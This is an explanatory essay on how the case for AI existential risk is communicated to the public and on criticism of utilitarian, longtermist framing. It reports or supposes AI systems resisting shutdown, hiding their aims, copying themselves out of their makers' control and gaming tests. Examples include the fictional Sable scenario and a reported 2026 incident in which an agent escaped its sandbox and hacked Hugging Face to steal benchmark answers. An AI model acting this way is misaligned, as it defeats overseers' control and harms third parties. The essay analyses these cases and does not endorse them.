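# Communicating existential risk from AI to the public, and the backlash against utilitarian framing

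## The claims, the audience and a short history

Some researchers and campaigners argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. For roughly two decades they debated this mostly among themselves, in academic papers and online forums, and since 2023 they have tried to persuade the general public. Many listeners find the argument hard to follow because it relies on several unfamiliar ideas. Others are put off by the moral philosophy that some advocates bring to it, which weighs people alive today against the vast numbers who might live later.

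### What the terms mean

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a danger that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore count, as would extinction. Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and an existential catastrophe is global and permanent. Even a world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside the category because humanity could eventually rebuild, though Bostrom added that endurable disasters can still be horrible.

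Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it had only one skill, as Bostrom explained in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Misaligned AI means a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine need not hate people to kill them, since its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

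The makers of today's systems face a practical version of this problem. Engineers build a chatbot by adjusting billions of numbers through automated training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as Jakub Kraus explained in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Nobody can read those numbers and work out what the finished system will do.

### Three separate claims

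Speakers and reporters often combine three claims: that AI could kill everyone, that this is likely enough to act on, and that a particular policy should follow. Each needs its own support, and people disagree about all three.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), rejects even the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity, which he regards as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Kraus accepts the possibility but doubts the confidence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In a review, Kraus found their case vivid but unproven, because nobody yet knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, or what will happen in the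 years before anyone builds one.

Whether to act on the danger depends on how likely it is and on how high a probability should prompt action. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the worry, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the same book that most people in AI safety see "some chance, 5 or 15 or 30 percent" of catastrophe, and guessed that MIRI's figure was about 95 to 99 percent. These are personal judgements, since there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. Alexander also gave a fair account of why sensible people ignore such numbers. Many warnings, from falling sperm counts to dying insects, would change everything if they were true, and waiting for firmer evidence has prevented a good deal of harm. When governments acted on the fear of overpopulation, they forcibly sterilised millions of people to prevent a disaster that never came. Alexander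 still thinks AI deserves more concern than most items on that list. Kraus thinks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

People who share this fear have drawn opposite conclusions about policy. In 2003 Bostrom judged that the overall risk seemed lowest if humanity built superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible", because a friendly one could protect people from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Alexander prefers to keep companies honest, fund research and help the more responsible firms stay in the race. In September 2026 the security experts in Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) looked at recorded incidents and called for tighter oversight. That same month Emily Forlini,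 in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), complained that the most famous warning had not said what anyone was supposed to do. A speaker who establishes the danger therefore still has to argue for a worldwide ban, since a listener can accept the danger and think the ban unworkable.

### The moral vocabulary

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian who can pay to save either one neighbour or five strangers would save the strangers. Expected value is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives (0.01 × 1,000), so someone who considers only expected value would prefer it to saving nine people for certain. Longtermism is the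 view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist donor might fund research on preventing civilisation-ending pandemics rather than a clinic that would help more people this year.

The remaining two terms, "impersonal" and "person-affecting", concern who counts. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Derek Parfit suggested "We ought to increase happiness" as an impersonal principle and "It is better to do what affects people for the better" as a person-affecting one. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live happily. On the impersonal view, having the child makes the world better because it adds a happy life. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway, so a couple who decide not to have the child have made nothing worse.

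Most people probably find the second answer more natural, but it seems less so in a different case. A woman can conceive now and have a child with a serious illness, or wait a few months and have a different, healthy child. It seems obvious that she should wait, even though waiting doesn't benefit the first child, who will then never exist. An impersonal view easily explains why she should wait. But *The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that on the simplest version of this view, enough extra people can make up for any loss in the quality of everyone's lives.

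The person-affecting view of extinction counts the deaths of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The impersonal view also counts everyone who would have lived afterwards. That larger total is still huge when multiplied by a small probability, which is why Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that on many theories of value even small reductions in the risk have "enormous expected value". Critics object to this multiplication. A writer in Fast Company Middle East called it a "questionable moral calculus", in which very unlikely catastrophes take precedence over probable harms that would not end the species.

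The prospect of dying along with everyone they know gives people enough reason to fear misaligned AI, even if they never think about the distant future. None of the best-known public appeals of 2023 and 2025 based its case on the number of people who might live in the future.

### From journals to cable news

In the early years, a handful of philosophers and independent researchers wrote about existential risk from AI for readers much like themselves. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The paperclip example appeared the next year in a conference volume on decision making in humans and machines. In 2003 Bostrom also estimated, in a journal of utilitarian philosophy, how many potential lives are lost for every century that humanity delays settling space. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in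 part to study such risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. MIRI spent most of its first 24 years on the technical question of how to build a superhuman system safely. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wider readership, and books by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell followed within five years.

The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 opened the subject to outsiders. MIRI credited it with shifting the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. On 22 March 2023 a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the company OpenAI, and wanted governments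 to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Their reasons included propaganda, the loss of jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. General newspapers covered it within days. In South Africa the Daily Maverick reprinted it as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), with a billionaire's name in the headline. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little and replied with an article in *TIME* magazine.

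Two months later, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared the worry. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement named one danger from AI and proposed no policy, whereas the March letter had attached a definite policy to a loose collection of dangers. Leaving out policy probably made it easier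 for people who disagreed about what to do to sign the same sentence.

MIRI then shifted its focus from technical research to persuasion, because its leaders had concluded that the research was moving too slowly to prevent disaster. Its 2024 strategy was to persuade the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It named policymakers as its main audience, followed by their trusted advisers and the general public, whose demands elected politicians want to satisfy. The plan included a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs on 16 September 2025, hoping to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people", and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Within about a week, Soares was on American public radio (KPBS, 2025). A new statement from the Future of Life Institute, dated the same month, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until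 scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), much of the backlash against AI until late summer 2026 was about tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. Then, in the second week of September, a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X, and extinction "dominated headlines and cable news", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The warnings now came from current and former employees of AI companies, who were addressing the general public. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Nick Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same thing to far smaller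 audiences.

### Specialists and the public

Specialists debating each other share definitions, expect qualifications and can usually consult the whole paper. A member of the public may see only a single sentence in a headline, and has to judge the speaker as well as the claim.

A sentence in Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how much the audience matters. After listing disasters including both world wars, smallpox and AIDS, Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The sentence began by acknowledging how tragic such events are for the people they strike. For the journal's readers, it distinguished catastrophes that left humanity's long-term fate unchanged from those that would end the species. But to someone whose family died in one of those wars, the quoted words sound like contempt for the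 dead.

The 2023 extinction statement worked on the public because it was short and because of who signed it, but it offers no mechanism, probability or evidence, and a specialist journal would have rejected it. Its organisers clearly knew they had two audiences. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, posted on a forum for people already versed in the subject, they wrote that they hoped to bring "AI x-risk (existential risk) further into the overton window". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), written for reporters, contained no such jargon. It quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb, recalled how few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

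People inside the field see a chief executive's signature on a warning as a kind of admission that those building the technology fear it too, but outsiders can take it as a sales pitch. Casey Newton, in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), took the warnings seriously but conceded that AI companies are flawed messengers who can reasonably be suspected of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulation that suits them. Natasha Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), went further and argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich.

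Insiders can also misjudge how much a listener has already heard. Alexander reminded readers of Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that 66 percent of Americans had never used ChatGPT and that 20 percent had never heard of it. MIRI faced the same problem when it began to write for newcomers. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes many false starts and a persistent internal disagreement. The senior staff knew from long experience how clever people in their own circle misread the argument. The newly hired writers had taught difficult ideas to mainstream audiences and expected some of those readers to struggle with anything technical. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by the spring of 2024 the communications manager saw the disagreement as a major obstacle to publishing anything. The team resolved some of it through discussion and began testing messages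 on people outside MIRI to address the rest.

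## Inferential distance: why the case for misaligned AI is hard to explain

MIRI's writers were arguing about a problem that Yudkowsky had described 17 years earlier in a blog post, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and a speaker's claim. A hunter who has found an oasis only needs to say where it is, because everyone in the tribe knows why water matters. A claim in modern science can be a hundred steps from common knowledge, and the scientist who makes it may have learned those steps so long ago that they now seem obvious.

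Yudkowsky's main example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. Physicists find this persuasive because they have learned from the history of their subject to respect simple explanations. Even a physicist who had never heard of evolution would be easy to convince, according to *Inferential Distance*, a short definition on LessWrong, the forum associated with Yudkowsky. Someone without that training finds the remark mildly interesting and notices that the biologist treats it as decisive. The biologist comes across as arrogant and decides that the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky thought that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. They can't save time by mentioning how much background the listener lacks, because that just sounds condescending.

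Yudkowsky traced the habit to prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200 and shared nearly all their knowledge. Anyone who said something with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish. This is speculation, but the advice doesn't depend on it.

### Jargon, intelligence and disagreement

YouGov found in April 2026 that 34 percent of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", the kind of AI behind chatbots. A speaker can easily define the term for everyone else, but the definition doesn't explain how such a model could end up with a goal that nobody gave it. To understand that, people need to know how engineers make one, and most have the wrong picture. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an academic's analysis of an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, reports that 45 percent thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and a third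 thought programmers had written down rules for how to write. Only 28 percent knew that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better. Both mistakes make misaligned AI seem less worrying, because programmers could presumably rewrite a bad rule and a database has no goals.

The inferential distance can be just as large for people with technical training. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, and found that 63 percent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the tendency of an AI system to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because they help with almost any final goal. Only 2 percent were equally unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which suggests that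 the gap was not due to a lack of technical ability.

Some people understand the argument and reject it, but Field suspected that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism among experts, and Field's survey offers some support for this. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it, so their views may have led to their knowledge rather than the reverse. Field also gave some respondents a short warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others a short news article that never mentioned extinction. Opinions barely changed in any group. Five minutes of reading may be too little to explain the argument, or the respondents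 may simply have disagreed.

The idea of inferential distance is easy to abuse, since a speaker can always reply that a sceptic hasn't understood yet. A fair check is whether the sceptic can state the argument in a form that its supporters would accept. Kraus did so, and *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lays out the reasoning before listing the gaps in it. Supporters need to answer critics like these, and explaining the argument at greater length doesn't do that.

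### The argument in six steps

People who summarise the argument divide it differently. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reduces it to three steps. Six are more useful for explaining it, because lay listeners tend to object at six different places:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. They will build it soon.
3. It will pursue goals.
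4. Those goals will differ from the ones its makers intended.
5. It will resist correction.
6. It will be able to defeat humanity.

More Americans associate AI with chatbots than with science fiction. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, the most common answer, while only 8 percent named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. A chatbot waits for a question, answers it and stops. To follow the case for misaligned AI, a listener who pictures a chatbot has to imagine a machine that makes long-range plans nobody requested.

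The earliest objection is that a computer only does what people program it to do, so it can't become cleverer than they are. Chess programs disproved this decades ago by beating the people who wrote them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones, and that airplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed out of reach. Informed critics are more likely to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Only 27 percent of the experts Field surveyed, in a study published in February 2025, thought existing methods could produce an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. AI has improved greatly since then.

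Many people would grant all this but still call it a problem for their grandchildren. Some companies, however, say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. They stand to make a great deal of money from it and can use AI to speed up their own research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Even *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls sceptics too complacent if they rely on superintelligence being far away. In Field's survey, 42 percent of experts were sceptics of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid naming a date, and their title begins with "if". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 can therefore accept every other step and disagree only about the urgency.

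The third step naturally prompts the question "Why would it want to?", and the word "want" causes most of the confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as one might say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Stockfish feels nothing, but it defends its queen and sets traps because those moves lead to victory. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks produces the same kind of behaviour on a larger scale. Grace gives two further reasons to expect this: companies will pay for systems that pursue goals, and a system with some goals may come to pursue them more consistently over time. Still, Stockfish pursues nothing beyond the chess game, and it has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program. Whether a system that is very good at its tasks would develop aims beyond them remains in dispute. In Field's survey, 37 percent of experts expected future AI systems to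 be tools without goals of their own, while 51 percent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

People who worry about misaligned AI argue that engineers don't know how to give a system good goals, the obvious solution, because they can't read what it learns in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children, yet produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. A system trained to be helpful might likewise acquire an odd taste that only shows up in new circumstances. Kraus thinks the comparison is weak because nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop the training, test the system and change it. Their employers also need to sell a useful product and obey the law, and AI itself could help the engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the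 problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus calls the second claim "rather" bold. It seems hard to rule out a system that produces useful ideas about safety and reliably avoids killing people.

Probably the most common objection is that someone could unplug the AI. The answer is instrumental convergence. A system will do worse at almost any goal after someone switches it off, so a capable one has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death. It might behave perfectly until it had copied itself to computers that its makers don't control. About a third of Field's experts agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, though the few safety researchers in the sample disagreed strongly. Kraus accepts that such a system might try to hide, and suggests ways to catch it. Cheap language models could constantly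 read its memory, its emails and everything else it writes, and better security could stop it from stealing a copy of itself.

At this point a listener may say "that's the Terminator". The remark treats the claim as fiction, so a reply about robots won't help much. It is better to describe what an AI could do without robots. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it could think thousands of times faster than a person and copy itself in minutes. It might also discover weapons nobody had imagined, and they compare the resulting war to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. A biologist has to wait for an experiment to finish, however quickly they think, and biological laboratories can tighten their security. There may also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and some might help stop the attacker. Yudkowsky and Soares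 expect those agents to side with each other, since nobody would know how to steer them either. That reply depends on the fourth step, so someone who thinks alignment is manageable has reason to doubt the sixth step too.

### Multiplying the steps

*The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog post by a writer who finds the argument plausible, says that it needs only a few steps and that "none of them are obviously wrong". This could be true and the conclusion could still be unlikely. Suppose that each of the six steps has a probability of 80 percent:

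0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

Someone who finds every step convincing would then put the chance of extinction at about 26 percent. At 90 percent per step the result is 53 percent, and at 50 percent it is below 2 percent. Each step would have to be about 99 percent certain to reach 95 percent, the lower end of Alexander's guess about MIRI. Small disagreements about the steps therefore lead to large disagreements about the conclusion.

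The multiplication is correct only if each number is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones are true. People who estimate the steps separately can get a badly wrong answer, because the same facts often make several steps true together. For example, the last two steps might both depend on how capable superintelligence is. It might have an 80 percent chance of being far more capable than people, in which case it would have a 95 percent chance of resisting correction and, independently, a 95 percent chance of being able to defeat humanity. If it were only slightly more capable, both chances would be 20 percent. Each step would then have an overall probability of 80 percent (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). Multiplying the two gives 64 percent, but the real probability of both is 73 percent (0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2²). If the six steps were always either all true or all false, the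 answer would be 80 percent rather than 26.

A sceptic can also lower the final figure by splitting one step into several. "It will resist correction" could become three claims: the system realises that people may correct it, it tries to hide its aims, and it succeeds in hiding them. If each gets 80 percent, the final figure drops from 26 percent to 17, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. To be consistent, the sceptic would have to give each smaller claim about 93 percent, which feels high for a claim one has only just heard.

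A pessimist could use the same trick by listing six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, giving each an 80 percent chance, and concluding that survival has a 26 percent chance. The six-step chain also covers only one system, whereas companies will build many. If ten systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would escape.

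None of this makes extinction likely. The total probability can't be higher than that of the least likely step, so a critic who gives humanity a 90 percent chance of winning the final conflict can't consistently put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. Asking people which step they doubt most is more useful than asking for their total estimate.

### Analogies and scenarios

Listeners also drop out along the way. If a fifth of the remaining listeners stopped following at each of six steps, about a quarter of the audience would reach the end, which is a good reason to look for shortcuts.

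An analogy lets the speaker skip several steps by starting from something the listener knows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers understand the numbers inside a model about as well as parents understand a baby's genes. This comparison is easy to grasp and corrects the belief that programmers wrote the model's rules. But it is also rather comforting, since most babies grow up to be decent people. Bostrom's paperclip machine can make it sound as if the disaster happened because somebody gave a silly order, and a more sensible order would have prevented it. The harder claim to explain is that engineers can't reliably give a system any particular goal.

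Analogies also lead to more analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence to that of launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and defending a computer network. Some engineering faults in a probe appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than the operators can respond, and a network has to withstand an intelligent attacker. Yudkowsky and Soares add that superintelligence is worse than a nuclear weapon in several ways, since bombs don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons were developed from explosives that already killed people, while the predecessors of superintelligence are mostly harmless chat assistants. Both remarks are reasonable, but neither is much evidence of how hard alignment is. *The Basic Case For Doom* argues that Yudkowsky's parables and metaphors can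 hide an argument that is simpler without them.

Writers can answer the question "but how, exactly?" with a scenario. Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell the story of Sable, an AI system that gets around its safeguards and steals a copy of itself. It gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. The story makes the danger easier to picture, but every added detail makes that exact story less likely, because all of the details have to happen. Readers may also think that the argument depends on the pandemic, and if they then find a flaw in that part of the story, they will feel that they have refuted the whole argument.

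Kraus found several flaws in the Sable scenario. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks and blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anybody suspecting an AI. Kraus's broader complaint is that the rest of the world does not change while Sable acts, even though job losses, scams and smaller disasters would probably have alarmed people long before.

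*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, avoids part of this problem. It describes governments and rival companies reacting to events month by month, and it has two endings, only one of which is extinction. But because the title names a year, people may treat the story as a forecast and dismiss the argument if the year passes uneventfully.

Vivid stories can also put experts off. Field's survey included an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as an emotionally powerful scenario of the near future. Readers rated Russell's sober excerpt the most convincing, though the differences were small. One respondent complained that the reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

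### Demonstrations and real incidents

A demonstration lets people watch something happen instead of imagining it. Anyone can play chess against Stockfish and see that they will lose, even though they can't predict any of its winning moves. This is a good answer to listeners who won't believe in a defeat until someone explains exactly how it would happen. However, chess has fixed rules, and losing a game has no serious consequences. Laboratory tests are closer to the real worry, but a sceptic can object that researchers arranged the situation and told the model to misbehave.

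In July 2026, OpenAI was running one such test, a benchmark of how well two of its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened their usual safeguards. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that an agent running on the models escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent was looking for the hidden answers to the test, and it accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed another escape a day before it took responsibility for the attack. In that case, a model that the company had not yet released left its test environment and posted to the website GitHub.

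Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the Hugging Face attack as the first real loss of control over an AI, and that many called it a "warning shot". The attack gave campaigners, for the first time, an event that a listener could look up. Senator Josh Hawley wrote a letter with 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

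The attack is good evidence for parts of the argument. A system pursued a goal with great persistence, used a method its makers did not want, and got past the barriers around it. People who find the third and fourth steps absurd now have to explain this behavior. The attack is much weaker evidence for the last two steps, because the goal came from OpenAI's own test and stealing the answers to an exam falls far short of defeating humanity.

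It also bears on Kraus's criticism of the Sable story. Hugging Face noticed that the attack was unusually automated, which fits Kraus's view that people would suspect an AI. But the company had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Apparently, an AI can do some damage before anyone knows where it came from.

The news coverage gave a different impression. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* said that the agent "ran amok", which suggests a rebellion. In the same magazine, Stokel-Walker asked specialists whether that was right. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, thought that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to call it rogue because hacking another company was clearly outside what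 OpenAI intended, but he did not mean that it had developed malicious goals. Lay listeners need this distinction between acting outside the developer's intentions and having malicious goals, but a headline is too short to explain it.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website for general readers, presents the attack somewhat like a crime story with a large cast. About 700 agents took part, at least twenty asked themselves whether they should take part in this or other cheating, three considered warning people, and none did. These figures, which come from transcripts of the agents' reasoning, are striking and make it easy to imagine a gang of criminals with guilty consciences. Readers who remember the attack that way may conclude that the solution is to build nicer machines, or that machines without feelings are safe.

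People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) of how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. People with a background in computer science, or long experience of chatbots, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices took it as the machine's decision and became afraid of AI in general. Neither reaction helps much in judging an escaped agent. Calling the escape an error ignores how capable the agent was, and calling it a decision to rebel ignores that the agent was working on an assigned task. The limited damage is just as ambiguous, because one person will see a near miss and another will reasonably point out that everyone survived.

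### Understanding and alarm

It is possible to frighten people without explaining anything. On the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of more than 10 percent for human extinction "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only answer "Wow. Oh my god", as Ball recounted with some dismay. The number and Hinton's reputation could have terrified a viewer who had heard none of the six steps.

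In conversation, a speaker has a better chance of finding out which step in the argument the listener is missing. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes meetings with British parliamentarians held on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. A politician who thinks programmers write a chatbot's rules can say so in a meeting, and the speaker can start from there, whereas a writer or a television guest has to guess what the audience believes.

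Kestin and Soares measured how an audience's estimates of AI risk changed after about an hour of talk and discussion. In March 2026 Soares summarized the book at Harvard in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then raised objections in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unhindered, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

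These results could mean that newcomers had learned something the experts already knew, or that they were easier to impress. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign of greater clarity. But a persuasive speaker can produce confidence without clarity, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and the speaker helped write up the results. More importantly, respondents didn't have to explain how AI might cause extinction, so their answers can't show whether they had followed the argument.

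Field's survey has the same gap. It recorded what experts believed before and after reading the passage and whether they found it convincing, but not whether they could repeat its reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a test in which lay listeners had to do so, though one wouldn't be hard to design. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers explained to some participants how language models work and then gave them a short quiz. One question was about how a model generates text, and the wrong answers included using a search engine and following strict rules. A quiz on the extinction argument could include a question about why an AI with a harmless goal might still stop people from switching it off, with hatred of humanity as one of the wrong answers.

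## The argument from the number of future lives

Someone who accepts that misaligned AI could cause human extinction may still wonder how extinction compares with poverty, disease or war. Bostrom argued that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent an enormous number of later lives. The argument persuaded a group of philosophers and some very rich donors, and it also became the basis for some of the strongest criticism of them.

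### One second of delay

Bostrom first made the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper of 2003. The stars shine on empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people. Every moment before humanity settles other solar systems therefore costs lives that people could have lived. To estimate the loss, Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than the Earth does now:

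10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people

If each person lives for about a century, a century of delay means the loss of 10²³ lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss per second is more than 10¹³ lives, or ten trillion. Even this conservative estimate is over a thousand times the number of people alive today. If future people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. Bostrom added that the exact numbers mattered less than "the fact that they are huge".

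Bostrom concluded that this argument favors safety far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would remove 1 percent of it, while extinction would remove all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reasoning, postponing superintelligence for a century would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

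Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom showed that the argument doesn't need space travel. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for the next billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

Bostrom also made the argument with simulated minds, which could live the equivalent of 10⁵² ordinary lives. He calculated that even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 10²⁰ people. His own figures give a result ten billion times larger (10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives). The error doesn't change his conclusion, which suggests that the argument depends little on getting the numbers right.

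The same paper quotes a thought experiment by Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, a prediction psychologists have since tested. He himself thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a billion years.

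Bostrom's practical advice was to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this a rule of thumb and accepted that other things matter morally too. He also listed reasons to prevent extinction that have nothing to do with adding up lives, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. But those reasons don't produce the enormous numbers. For that, the argument needs five premises:

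1. The future could contain an astronomical number of good lives.
2. Possible people count, even if they would otherwise never exist.
3. Value adds up without limit, no matter when people live.
4. Expected value should govern choices, even when the probabilities are tiny.
5. People can tell which actions lower the risk.

### Objections and replies

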